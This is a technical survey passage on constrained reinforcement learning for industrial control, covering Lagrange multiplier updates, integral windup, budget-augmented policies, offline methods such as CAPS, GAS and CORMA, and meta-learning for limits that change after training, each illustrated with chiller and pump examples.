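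The average can also meet the cap while violations continue indefinitely. Suppose chiller 1 used 1 unit of power per unit of cooling and chiller 2 used 2. The total power would be 6 − u1. The best u1 would be its maximum of 2.5 at any price below 1 and its minimum of 1 at any price above 1, so no price singles out the cap of 1.5. The updates would switch chiller 1 between 2.5 and 1, and it would spend a third of the time at 2.5. Its average output would be exactly 1.5, as the theorem guarantees, but it would run 1 unit above its cap for eight hours a day.

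Calvo-Fullana and colleagues designed the method for such problems. In their example, a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third. No fixed pair of multipliers is enough to determine a policy that does this. If both are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the third region, and if one is larger than both 1 and the other multiplier, the robot stays in that multiplier's region permanently. If both equal 1, all policies score the same. Girstl and colleagues write that alternating training is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, given unlimited data, because constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap. The example shows that this claim is too strong. Without a duality gap, the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian may still break the limits.

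In simulation, updating the multiplier during operation made the robot alternate between regions and meet its time requirements on average. Ordinary alternating training produced similar switching, but more slowly. After the multiplier crossed the critical value, the policy trained this way took about 8,000 more episodes to learn the new behaviour, while a policy that received the multiplier as an input switched at once. In a larger test, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. Each experiment used constant thresholds, so none tested what happens when a threshold changes.

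Later work has applied the method mostly to teams of simulated agents. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same update to divide tasks among them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the multipliers have to keep cycling when constraints conflict, because the policy for any fixed set of multipliers would violate at least one constraint. Cycling gives each constraint priority in turn, which works for tasks that can wait but could mean breaking each limit in turn on a plant. According to *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), a fixed step size leaves a bounded but persistent error in the multiplier, though in its experiments the final value was close to the optimum.

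Training a policy on multipliers also requires choosing a range for them, but a plant engineer usually knows the likely caps and not the corresponding multipliers. For chiller 1, caps from 1 to 2 correspond to multipliers from 6 down to 0. If training draws multipliers only up to 4, a cap of 1.2 will eventually push λ outside the trained range. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation* points out that the original method doesn't prescribe how to draw the multipliers. The paper also adds switching costs and minimum running times to its network problem. The two-hour switching rule in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants would require these additions too.

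An engineer could shorten the transition by running the multiplier updates on a simulator as soon as the operator enters the new cap. Nine simulated updates take seconds, and the real plant can then start with a multiplier close to 4.8. Updates on the real plant would only need to correct the remaining error caused by differences between the simulator and the plant.

### Multiplier growth under an infeasible limit

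At a load of 3, chiller 1 can't go below 1, so a cap of 0.9 on it is infeasible. If the multiplier λ starts at 3 and the step size is 2, then after five updates λ is above 6 and chiller 1 is at its minimum. Chiller 1 stays 0.1 over the cap from then on, so every further update adds 0.2 to λ. After 100 updates, λ is about 25.

The damage continues after the operator corrects the mistake. If the cap returns to 1.5, chiller 1 runs 0.5 below it and λ falls by 1 per update. Chiller 1 stays at 1 until λ drops below 6, which takes 20 updates, or 40 hours at two hours each. Control engineers call this integral windup, and it also occurs in PID controllers when a valve is already fully open. The theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues excludes this case because it assumes that some policy satisfies every limit.

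During training, a very large multiplier also makes the policy updates too large. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which trains characters for video games, simulated an impossible constraint and found that the growing multiplier destabilized learning. It fixed this by passing the multipliers through a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Stooke and colleagues keep the updates bounded by dividing the objective by 1 + λ. With λ = 25, the cap gets 96% of the weight and the power gets 4%.

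This normalization stabilizes training, but at 4% the policy learns very little about saving power. The underlying multiplier also continues to grow, so recovery is as slow as before. Bohez and colleagues also set a maximum for the multiplier itself. This prevents windup, but it cannot enforce any limit that requires a larger multiplier. With a maximum of 4, for example, chiller 1 would settle at 1.33 despite a cap of 1.2. Ubisoft notes more generally that constraints are certain to take priority eventually only if their multipliers can outgrow the reward.

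For runtime constraints, it is better to check that a new limit is feasible before using it in the multiplier update, and to pause the update while the limit can't be met. Even feasible limits can cause trouble when there are several of them. In a Ubisoft test with five constraints, ordinary Lagrangian training produced a character so cautious that it didn't learn to reach its goal. Adding a minimum level of task success as another constraint solved this. The equivalent for the chillers is a requirement to cover the building's load.

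### Proportional and derivative terms

The standard update adds up all past violations, which makes it a purely integral controller. Stooke and colleagues observed the usual weakness of such controllers in training, where cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart. They replaced the update with a PID rule:

Δ = J − d,  I ← max(0, I + Δ),  D = max(0, J − previous J)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

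The proportional term K_P·Δ reacts to the current violation, and the derivative term K_D·D reacts to a rising cost, even when the cost is within the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero restores the standard update. Stooke and colleagues show for a simplified continuous-time problem that the proportional term adds damping, but they leave a rigorous analysis of the combined rule to future work, so their support for it is mostly experimental.

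The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which contact with hazards incurs a cost. With a four-legged robot and cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, the proportional term damped large oscillations and kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot. A faster integral term alone also suppressed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the reward. Each limit had its own training runs, and none of the resulting policies received the limit as an input.

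PID updates therefore don't make a frozen policy adjustable. Engineers could use them to retrain a policy for a new threshold or combine them with a policy that receives the multiplier. In the chiller example, one update with K_I = 2 alone reduces the excess from 0.3 to 0.2. Adding K_P = 2 reduces it to 0.1, but the excess then falls more slowly and takes 12 updates in all to drop below 0.01. The total excess is the same either way, because λ settles at 4.8 only when the accumulated violation has risen by 0.9. The derivative term doesn't react to the new cap, since it depends on changes in cost and not in the threshold. The proportional and derivative terms help most when the response lags behind the multiplier, as it does in training or on a slow plant.

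Retraining for a new limit requires choosing a starting value for λ. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) studies policies that learn first from recorded data and then by trial. Starting λ too low failed to bring the cost down, and starting it too high prevented the policy from exploring actions with high rewards. To address this, the paper uses a PID update that also adapts its own gains, keeping each between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value.

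Other researchers have since proposed different update rules. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a method that estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost. It treats the PID and standard updates as special cases of this method, which it tests only in simulation. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that an exact solution for the multiplier jumps between its extremes, and change the objective to avoid this. An older alternative adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian, but according to *CSPO* (2026), this can itself cause rapid multiplier growth and oscillation in deep reinforcement learning.

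### Making the remaining budget an input

For a limit on total cost, the policy can do without a multiplier in service or in training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the policy the remaining budget z, which starts at the threshold d and shrinks with every cost:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(xₜ, uₜ)) / γ_c,  z₀ = d

Here γ_c is a discount factor for costs. It is 1 in the experiments, so each cost is simply subtracted. The policy gets its normal reward as long as z is zero or more, but once z is negative, it gets a large fixed penalty n at every step instead.

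For example, chiller 1 has a budget of 14 unit-hours for an eight-hour shift. After four hours at 1.75, it has 7 left. If the operator cuts the total to 12, the software subtracts 2 from z, and the best setting for the remaining four hours is 5/4 = 1.25. A well-trained policy that also receives the time left can switch to this setting at the next step, without a period of violations while a Lagrange multiplier adjusts. Feasibility is also easy to check, since chiller 1 must supply at least 1 unit at a load of 3 and therefore needs at least 4 unit-hours for the remaining four hours.

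The guarantee is also stronger than one for averages. If n is infinite and some policy has a finite expected penalty, the optimal policy stays within the budget in every run with probability one. Training needs a finite n, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows. They assume bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and a plant whose behaviour changes continuously with state and action. A chiller that is either on or off can break the last assumption. The proof also covers only the optimal policy, which a trained network approximates.

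Their experiments include a test with varying budgets. They trained policies on a simulated task with a budget of 60, then tested them at 40 and 80. The results were similar to those of policies trained for 40 and 80, but some runs exceeded the budget. Policies trained with budgets drawn from 5 to 100 kept to the limits better. All the test budgets were inside that range. (In the basic implementation, the software divides z by the budget, so it always starts at 1. When budgets vary, it should divide by a fixed number, or the policy can't tell a budget of 5 from one of 100.)

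With a single fixed budget, ordinary Lagrangian training met the limit on average but exceeded it in some runs. PID updates made training steadier but gave similar final results. The budget-tracking policies stayed within the limit in every test run on a swinging pendulum. On more complex Safety Gym tasks, they exceeded it in a few runs, and their average performance was lower than with Lagrangian training. Setting n to 10,000 or more led to more violations than setting it to 100, probably for numerical reasons.

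Sootla and colleagues did not test several constraints at once. In a plant that must keep running, their fixed penalty n also gives the policy no incentive to limit further violations after the budget runs out, because every step then incurs the same penalty whatever the policy does. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces n with a bounded penalty based on how much each step changes z, which should keep an incentive to limit violations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) tracks the accumulated cost in a similar way and extends the approach to limits on average cost and on the probability of exceeding a threshold.

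The remaining budget is less useful for a temperature limit, because the policy would still need the limit as a separate input, as it would with Yao and colleagues' cost allowance. If the budget allows no steps above the limit, z also stays at zero until the first violation, so it gives no warning.

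## Training from recorded plant data

Training with randomized limits or Lagrange multipliers needs thousands of trial episodes, which few plants can supply without a simulator. Many plants lack an accurate enough simulator but have years of records. Five years of operation, recorded once per minute, gives about 2.6 million rows. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records alone. In *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, a Siemens study, Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023) name power generation and the process industries as fields where long trial phases are forbidden or very expensive.

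Each row of the data contains the plant's state, the operator's action and the next state. The engineer can score the same records against different limits, as with simulated runs, but can't add actions that nobody took.

### Settings that operators never used

Suppose a pump that can lift water 30 metres at full speed feeds a tank 8 metres above it, and operators have never run it below 60% of full speed. The records show 55% of full flow at 70% speed and 36% at 60% speed. At half speed, no water would reach the tank, because the maximum height a pump can lift water is proportional to the square of its speed, which gives only 7.5 metres. A straight line through the two recorded points would instead give 17% of full flow. A policy trained on these records could similarly predict some flow at half speed, and respond to a 50% speed cap by running the pump at that speed.

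Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse. Many algorithms train their value function by searching for the best next action, including actions that no operator tried. The network has no data on those actions, so some of its value estimates are too high and others too low. The search tends to select overestimates, or underestimates when it minimises a cost.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy as pessimism, which penalizes states or actions that the data doesn't cover. This makes sense while the limits stay the same, but it can do harm when a new limit falls outside the recorded data. A pessimistic policy would keep the pump above 60%, where the data is, and so break the 50% cap.

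The records must also cover the right combinations of limits and operating conditions. If the pump ran at 50% only on winter nights, they don't show what a 50% cap does at midday in summer. If operators mostly tighten limits during disturbances, as Vargan and colleagues describe, a network could also learn to attribute the disturbance's effects to the limit.

Before training, an engineer can count the hours in which the plant stayed within each likely cap at each load. If the records contain no such hours for an important cap, more years of similar records won't help. The engineer will need either a supervised test at that setting or a physical model of the plant.

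Errors in estimated cost are a further problem. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant error in estimated rewards may do no harm, because the best policy still ranks first. Costs, however, have to be compared with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 12, a policy with a true cost of 14 appears safe when its estimate is 3 too low.

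### Cost-to-go as an input

Liu and colleagues wanted a policy that accepts a new threshold without retraining. They argue that ordinary Lagrangian training is unsuitable because changing the threshold during training can make the multipliers unstable. Their Constrained Decision Transformer learns by imitation instead. It uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, and takes the recent states and actions of a run as input.

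For each step of a recorded run, the training software separately sums the costs and rewards that came afterwards to get the cost-to-go and the reward-to-go. The network receives both, along with the recent history, and learns to predict the operator's action. In service, the user enters a cost allowance and a reward target for the whole run, and the software subtracts each step's actual cost and reward from them. The cost-to-go is then the cost still allowed, like the remaining budget in Sootla and colleagues' method.

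Suppose the records contain three kinds of eight-hour shift at a load of 3, and the cost is the cooling that chiller 1 supplies.

| Chiller 1's setting | Total (unit-hours) | Cost-to-go after four hours | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 48 |
| 1.75 | 14 | 7 | 49.5 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 6 | 54 |

An operator now allows 14 unit-hours. If chiller 1 has already supplied 8 after four hours, the cost-to-go is 6. The training data include this value with a setting of 1.5, and copying that setting brings the total to exactly 14. If chiller 1 has supplied 10, the cost-to-go is 4. A setting of 1 would still meet the limit, but no recorded shift had such a low cost-to-go at that point, so the network has to extrapolate.

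The reward target can also conflict with the cost limit. If the user allows 12 unit-hours and asks for an electricity use of 48, no recorded shift meets both targets. *GAS* notes that the transformer cannot check whether its targets are feasible and has no rule that puts the cost limit ahead of the reward.

Liu and colleagues aim to cover thresholds between the lowest and highest total cost of any recorded run, which is 12 to 16 in this example. For each threshold in that range, they want the policy to earn at least as much as the best recorded run that stayed within the threshold. They acknowledge that noisy records can include lucky runs. For example, a shift might have used little electricity only because the day was cool, and a policy can't control the weather. They also found that adding a cost target to an existing decision transformer hardly ensured safety, so they changed the training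 as well.

### Switching between policies

CAPS, a method by Chemingui and colleagues, instead trains several policies on the same records and uses the threshold to choose between them at every step. One policy only maximizes reward, another only minimizes cost, and the rest maximize Q_r − λQ_c for different fixed values of λ, where Q_r and Q_c estimate future reward and future cost. Most of the training effort goes into those two value functions. The policies share most of one network, so adding another policy takes little extra training.

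At each step, every policy proposes an action, and the controller chooses as follows:

1. Add the cost so far to Q_c for each proposed action, and keep the actions whose sum is within the threshold.
2. Among those, take the action with the highest Q_r.
3. If no action passes, take the one with the lowest Q_c.

Q_c assumes that the lowest-cost policy takes over after the proposed action. An action therefore passes the check if the controller could still meet the threshold by following that policy from then on. The threshold appears only in this check, so an operator can change it at any step, much as in predictive control.

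This rule can make the controller use too much of a budget early. Suppose three policies set chiller 1 to 2, 1.5 and 1, and its budget is 14 unit-hours over eight hours. In the first hour, a setting of 2 passes because following it with seven hours at 1 gives a total of 9. It keeps passing through the sixth hour, by which point chiller 1 has used 12 unit-hours and only a setting of 1 passes for the last two hours. The controller keeps to the budget but wastes electricity, as in the earlier example of a shift budget. This happens because Q_r ignores cost, and so doesn't account for the benefit of saving some of the budget for later.

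It also uses the whole budget, so if Q_c is too low, the total can exceed the threshold. The safety guarantee from Chemingui and colleagues assumes that Q_c is exact, although they note that it extends to errors of a known maximum size. In tests on 38 simulated tasks, the better of the two versions stayed within its limits on 34 and earned the highest reward on 18 of those. A version with only two policies, one for reward and one for cost, was competitive with the larger sets.

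### Results under tight and loose limits

The constraint-conditioned actor-critic, which Guo and colleagues published in 2025, gives the threshold to both the policy and the value functions. It is similar to Yao and colleagues' approach but trains only on recorded data.

*GAS* compares this method, the transformer and CAPS with its own method, which is designed to combine good parts of different runs, an ability called stitching. If one recorded shift went well in the morning and another in the afternoon, a policy that imitates whole runs may not learn to join the two good halves. The *GAS* method cuts the runs into segments of different lengths. It then trains two networks to estimate, for a given state and pair of targets, the best reward that the segments achieved within the cost limit and the cost that went with it. The policy receives these estimates together with the user's targets,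 so an unrealistic reward target does less damage.

Training gives segments that exceed the current estimate more weight than those that fall below it, to find the best reward without relying on rare lucky segments. At a setting of 0.9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.99, the policy became unsafe on a drone task, which the paper attributes to lucky segments.

The table shows results on simulated robot tasks. Tight limits were 10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost, and loose limits were 70%, 80% and 90%. Reward is shown as a fraction of the highest reward in the data, and cost as a fraction of the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation. The averages cover the eight tasks that the paper averages, while the count covers all twelve.

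| Method | Reward, tight | Cost, tight | Tasks over a tight limit | Reward, loose | Cost, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.67 | 1.12 | 8 of 12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 4 of 12 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Constraint-conditioned actor-critic | 0.55 | 1.31 | 7 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| *GAS* | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0 of 12 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The transformer exceeded tight limits by 12% on average and used only 76% of the loose ones, losing some reward. The actor-critic's results varied most between tasks. Under tight limits, it reached nearly four times the limit on one task, while on another it used almost none of the limit and earned little reward.

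The figures for *GAS* are good, but each one averages results across three limits. A policy could exceed the 10% limit and still average below 1 by staying well below the 30% limit. This could have happened on two tasks, where *GAS* averaged 0.96. But on the tasks where the paper plots each limit separately, the average cost never exceeded the limit.

The paper acknowledges two weaknesses that could matter more in a plant. Its stitching selects better segments from safe data but doesn't combine safe and unsafe runs into new safe ones. The policy also lacks the transformer's memory of earlier steps. A ten-step memory made little difference to the transformer on a simulated car task, but in a reactor whose coolant takes two minutes to have any effect, the policy needs its commands from a minute ago as input.

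### Three budgets at once

Operators often tighten several limits together, but the methods above mostly deal with one. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to three cost budgets. Their simulated robots had one budget for collisions or leaving an area, one for moving too fast and one for moving too slowly. The two speed limits resemble the upper and lower limits on a controlled variable.

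The method has one expert network for each constraint. Each expert receives the cost-to-go for its own budget, but not for the others, and predicts how much reward is still achievable within that budget. The prediction is a normal distribution, so it includes a measure of uncertainty. A small router network computes each expert's weight from the state and the share of each budget that is left. The method multiplies the weighted distributions and samples a reward target from the product. A final network then computes the action from this target, the recent history and all the remaining budgets. This network uses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that processes long sequences faster.

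For example, one expert may predict a reward of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and another a reward of 60 with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the combined mean is 68, closer to the more certain expert. This is still above the stricter expert's typical range, and setting too high a reward target leads such policies to break their limits. If the router gives the stricter expert 90% of the weight, the mean falls to 61. Safety therefore depends on the router identifying which budget matters most at the moment.

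Separate experts clearly helped the policy stay within its limits. When Ni and colleagues replaced them with a single network for all the budgets, the policy broke at least one limit in all 15 tests with three constraints.

Ni and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to plants where operators have tightened each limit at some time but never all of them together. They removed every run that met all the budgets from the training data, so the policy had to combine parts of other runs. On average, CORMA stayed within its budgets on all 12 tasks, and a version of the Constrained Decision Transformer with several cost-to-go inputs did so on one. The remaining data still contained each part of the behaviour the policy needed, so the result doesn't extend to behaviour missing from the data, such as running a pump below 60% when it has never run that low.

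To test new combinations of budgets, Ni and colleagues measure how far a combination κ lies from the nearest combination κ′ in the trained region:

d = min over κ′ of √( (1/N) · Σᵢ ((κᵢ − κ′ᵢ)/κ′ᵢ)² )

N is the number of budgets. A shift counts as slight up to d = 0.05, moderate up to 0.10 and severe up to 0.15. With three budgets, a slight shift can change all of them by up to 5%, or only one by up to 8.7%. Cutting one of the three from 14 to 12 and leaving the others unchanged gives d = 0.08, which is moderate.

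The detailed zero-shot table covers nine three-constraint tasks. For each policy, cost means the largest of the three costs relative to its budget.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Highest cost on a task | Tasks within all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with several cost-to-go inputs | 85.2 | 1.85 | 2.50 | 0 of 9 |
| CORMA without experts and router | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2.33 | 2 of 9 |
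| CORMA with a transformer in place of Mamba | 81.9 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 3 of 9 |
| CORMA | 82.4 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 9 of 9 |

CORMA was the only method that stayed within its budgets on every task, and it gave up little reward. But this table covers only slight shifts. Ni and colleagues plot results for moderate and severe shifts on a single drone task, where CORMA also stayed within each budget. The table doesn't include CAPS or the constraint-conditioned actor-critic, the two other methods designed for changing thresholds.

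The distance also doesn't depend on whether budgets are tightened or loosened. Some test combinations loosened all the budgets, and a policy that ignored the change would still pass. Separate results for tightened budgets would be more informative.

CORMA's zero-shot results also warrant caution because it did worse on budget combinations that were in its training data, and new combinations should be harder. In 15 three-constraint tests on the training combinations, it stayed within all the budgets in 11 and exceeded a budget by up to 9% in the other four. If each figure in the zero-shot table averages several combinations, the average may hide some violations.

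All these comparisons, from the transformer to CORMA, use simulated robots and limits on accumulated cost. None tests a changed temperature limit or uses data from a working plant.

### Changing objectives while the policy runs

Weber and colleagues at Siemens studied a related problem, in which a gas turbine operator wants maximum power when demand is high but at other times prefers to save fuel, reduce wear or cut emissions. Their variable objective policy takes the weights of these goals as inputs, so the operator can change them while the policy is running.

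The method uses the records to build a simulator. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the simulator averages their predictions. The policy then trains on this simulator with randomly drawn weights. The software uses derivatives to calculate how to improve the policy, as in differentiable predictive control. The records don't need to contain runs with different goals, because the weights specify the goal and don't affect how the plant responds to a given action.

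Weber and colleagues tested the method on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that imitates the difficulties of controlling turbines and similar equipment. It has random noise and delays, and the controller can't observe 14 of its 20 state variables. To compensate, the policy receives the last ten sets of observations. It adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, and its reward is:

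r = −C − Ω_F·F − Ω_S·Σ(S − S̄)²

C is consumption, F is fatigue, and the final term measures how much the shift setting S varied around its mean S̄ over the last ten steps. The operator chooses the weights Ω_F and Ω_S.

With the benchmark's standard weights of 3 and 0, the policy achieved an average return of −195 ± 3. Weber and colleagues consider this on par with offline methods trained for those weights alone. In their example runs with other weights, a higher Ω_F reduced fatigue but raised consumption, and a higher Ω_S made the shift setting swing less.

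They also changed an objective mid-run on a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the target position jumped from −1 to +1 metre, the policy moved the cart there. It kept the pole nearly upright on the way when balance had a high weight, but let the pole swing through and arrived sooner when the weight was lower.

The training data was unusually favourable. Weber and colleagues collected 200,000 steps on the Industrial Benchmark with uniformly random settings, which cover far more of the possible actions than normal operation would. Plant managers would not allow random settings on a real turbine. Another problem is that errors in a learned simulator accumulate. On the cart, training got worse when simulated runs were longer than about 80 steps, which could be a problem for slow processes.

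A second Siemens method, LION, lets the user decide how closely the policy should follow past operation. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced it, and Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023), in *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, extended it. At each simulated step, training maximizes:

λ · (predicted reward) − (1 − λ) · (squared difference from the past action)

The predicted reward is the lowest estimate from several models, and another network estimates what the previous controller would have done. The policy receives λ as an input. It imitates past operation at λ = 0 and only maximizes predicted reward at λ = 1. A cautious user can start at 0 and increase λ gradually.

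Swazinna and colleagues automated this search. One strategy raises λ until the return falls below that of past operation, then goes back to the best value found. They tested it on 19 data sets, most of them from the Industrial Benchmark, where three fixed controllers had run with 0 to 100% random actions. Such data are closer to plant records than purely random data are. The strategy almost never did worse than past operation during the search, and its final returns nearly matched those of the best alternatives. On a real plant, each value of λ would need a run long enough to measure the return.

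*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists as a limitation that imitation becomes difficult when different people operated the system at different times, as is common in plants. If one operator keeps a valve at 30% and another at 70%, a network trained to minimize squared error will output 50%, which neither operator used.

### Why a preference weight is not a limit

Both Siemens methods let users adjust a policy while it runs, but neither lets them set a limit. Suppose an operator wants to keep chiller 1's output at or below 1.5 but can only put a weight on it. As with a fixed Lagrange multiplier, a weight that gives an output of exactly 1.5 at a load of 3 lets chiller 1 exceed the limit when the load rises. When the load falls to 2.6, the same weight gives 1.23, although 1.5 would be allowed and would use less electricity. The operator would have to adjust the weight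 every time the load changed.

Following past operation more closely doesn't enforce a new limit either. If operators always ran the pump above 60% speed, lowering λ moves the policy back towards those speeds, which all exceed a 50% cap.

Weber and colleagues did not test a real limit, but their method could in principle accept one. It works with any reward that has usable derivatives and whose parameters the policy receives, so an engineer could add a penalty such as −Q·max(0, T − L)² and draw the temperature limit L at random during training. The penalty weight Q would still have to be large enough for the strictest limit, and the learned simulator would be reliable only for conditions that the records cover.

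## Meta-learning for constraints that arrive after training

If an operator adds a limit that the policy has no input for, the controller could still learn to obey it during operation. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need thousands of episodes. Meta-learning is meant to reduce that number by training the controller on many related tasks beforehand. A task is a complete reinforcement learning problem, with its own plant, reward and limits. Two tasks might have the same chillers but different caps, or the same cap but a worn chiller in one of them.

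Meta-learning takes three main forms:

1. A starting point. Training finds network weights from which a few gradient steps on a new task produce a good policy. The weights keep changing in service.
2. A policy with memory. A recurrent network or a transformer receives the recent history of measurements, actions, rewards and costs, and its actions change as that history grows. The weights stay fixed.
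3. An inferred description. A separate model condenses the history into a few numbers that describe the task, such as how strongly the plant responds to coolant, and the policy takes those numbers as inputs. Its weights also stay fixed.

### A starting point for a few updates

The best-known version of the first form is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. If Fᵢ(θ) is the loss on task i of a policy with weights θ, training alternates between two updates:

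inner:  θᵢ′ = θ − α·∇Fᵢ(θ)

outer:  θ ← θ − β·∇ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ′)

The inner update adapts the policy to one task. The outer update then adjusts the starting weights θ so that the adapted policies perform better, using a gradient computed by differentiating through the inner update.

Suppose the policy for the chillers at a load of 3 has a single weight, the setting u1 itself. With the right Lagrange multiplier for a cap L, the loss is 3·(u1 − L)² plus a constant, and an inner update with α = 0.1 removes 60% of the distance between u1 and L. If training uses caps of 1.2 and 1.8 equally often, the best starting point is 1.5. When an operator sets a cap of 1.2, u1 starts at 1.5 and moves to 1.32 after one update and 1.25 after two, exceeding the cap each time. Starting at 1.2 would avoid this, but the outer update doesn't favor it because it scores only the adapted policies.

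*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding et al., 2024) applies meta-learning to constrained Markov decision processes that arrive one after another. The inner algorithm, CRPO, updates the policy to increase reward when the policy is within its limits. When the policy exceeds a limit, CRPO instead reduces the quantity that limit applies to. After each task, the outer update moves the starting policy closer to the policy that CRPO found, giving more weight to states that this policy visits often. It also adjusts the step size for the next task.

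For a single task, they bound the expected cost above the threshold after M inner updates:

excess ≤ 2K/(αM) + 4αn/(1 − γ)³

K measures how much the best policy differs from the starting policy, α is the step size, n is the number of states times the number of actions, and costs lie between 0 and 1. The same bound applies to the lost reward. In a very small problem with n = 100 and γ = 0.99, the total cost can't exceed 100. With K = 1 and the best step size, guaranteeing an excess below 1 still takes 3.2 billion updates. A better starting policy with K = 0.01 reduces that to 32 million. The bound is far too loose to use as a safety margin, but it shows why the starting policy matters.

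Over T tasks, the average excess has this bound, where C is a constant:

average excess ≤ (C/√M) · √(1/√T + E/T + D²)

E is the total error from estimating the best policies, and D² measures how far the tasks' solutions lie from the best common starting policy. If D² is 0.04 and E is negligible, the second square root falls from 0.37 after 100 tasks to 0.22 after 10,000, and never goes below 0.2. Training on other limits therefore helps only to the extent that their solutions resemble the new limit's solution.

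The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, exact value estimates within each task, and mild regularity conditions on rewards and costs. The starting policy must also give every action at least some minimum probability, which on a plant would include actions that the new limit forbids. The bound covers only the policy that the updates return, not violations along the way. It also averages over tasks and counts negative values, so a task that ends 2 below its threshold offsets one that ends 2 above.

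Khattar and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, including a grid with holes and a two-link swinging arm. On both, it reached high reward and low violations faster than random starting policies or averages of earlier policies. On the arm, a policy trained for one other task earned more reward but did not satisfy both constraints. Khattar and colleagues describe the tasks as differing in parameters such as rewards and dynamics. Their plots mark an average threshold, so the thresholds probably varied too, but the main results don't separate the effects of a new threshold and a new plant.

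### History and a stated budget

The second form, a policy with memory, is now often called in-context reinforcement learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a cost budget. Its method, SCARED, trains a transformer that receives the current state, up to 1,500 steps of history and the budget left in the current episode. The user sets the budget, and the policy has to learn the rest of the task by trial and error.

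In one test, a simulated agent has to reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It receives its own position but not the positions of the goal or obstacles. There may be 25 obstacles, and each step onto one costs 1. The agent gets 50 episodes of up to 30 steps on the same grid. Simulated robots called Point and Car do a similar task in continuous space, and two others, HalfCheetah and Ant, have to adapt to new target speeds. The robots get 20 episodes of up to 75 steps. On the grid and for Point and Car, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the tests.

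Training requires the expected cost of every episode to stay within the budget, including the early episodes in which the policy is still exploring. It penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget, with one multiplier that rises with the largest excess. This works like the chiller penalty that enforces every cap once its weight reaches 6. Moeini and colleagues prove that if a policy and multiplier no longer change under these updates, the policy is optimal and within budget, but they do not prove that training reaches such a point.

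In the tests, rewards rose and costs fell from episode to episode in every environment. With larger budgets, the policy earned more reward, and its highest episode cost closely followed the budget. Nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The grid tests used budgets from 1 to 10 after training on 1 to 15, and the Point and Car tests used the training range of 10 to 50. The tests therefore included new obstacle positions but no budgets outside the training range.

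Moeini and colleagues also tested two methods that adapt by gradient steps, one of them MAML with a cost penalty. Neither changed its behaviour when the budget changed. This may be partly because the listed penalty weight was fixed at 1 and so didn't depend on the budget.

SCARED needs trial and error because the agent can't observe the obstacles and has to learn their positions from the costs it incurs. Trial and error would be a poor way to learn a temperature limit.

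### Checking each action against the remaining budget

In SCARED, the remaining budget is an input to the network, and nothing stops the policy from choosing an action that will probably overspend it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a check to the frozen policy. Several networks estimate the future cost of each candidate action A, and the check uses the highest estimate, Q(A). With a remaining budget B, it gives each action this weight:

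w(A) = p(A) · exp(−max(0, Q(A) − B))

Here p(A) is the policy's own probability for the action. (For continuous actions, the check samples eight candidates from the policy and leaves out p.) The weights, scaled to sum to 1, become the new probabilities.

Suppose two actions are equally likely, with predicted costs of 2 and 5. If 3 units of budget are left, the lower-cost action gets a probability of 88%. If the operator cuts the remaining budget to 2, this rises to 95%. Below 2, both actions overspend, and the higher-cost one keeps a 5% probability however little budget is left. The strength of the check also depends on the unit of cost, so an engineer would need to choose the scale deliberately. An action that overspends by 0.5 hours keeps 61% of its weight, but if the same overspend is measured as 30 minutes, the action keeps almost none.

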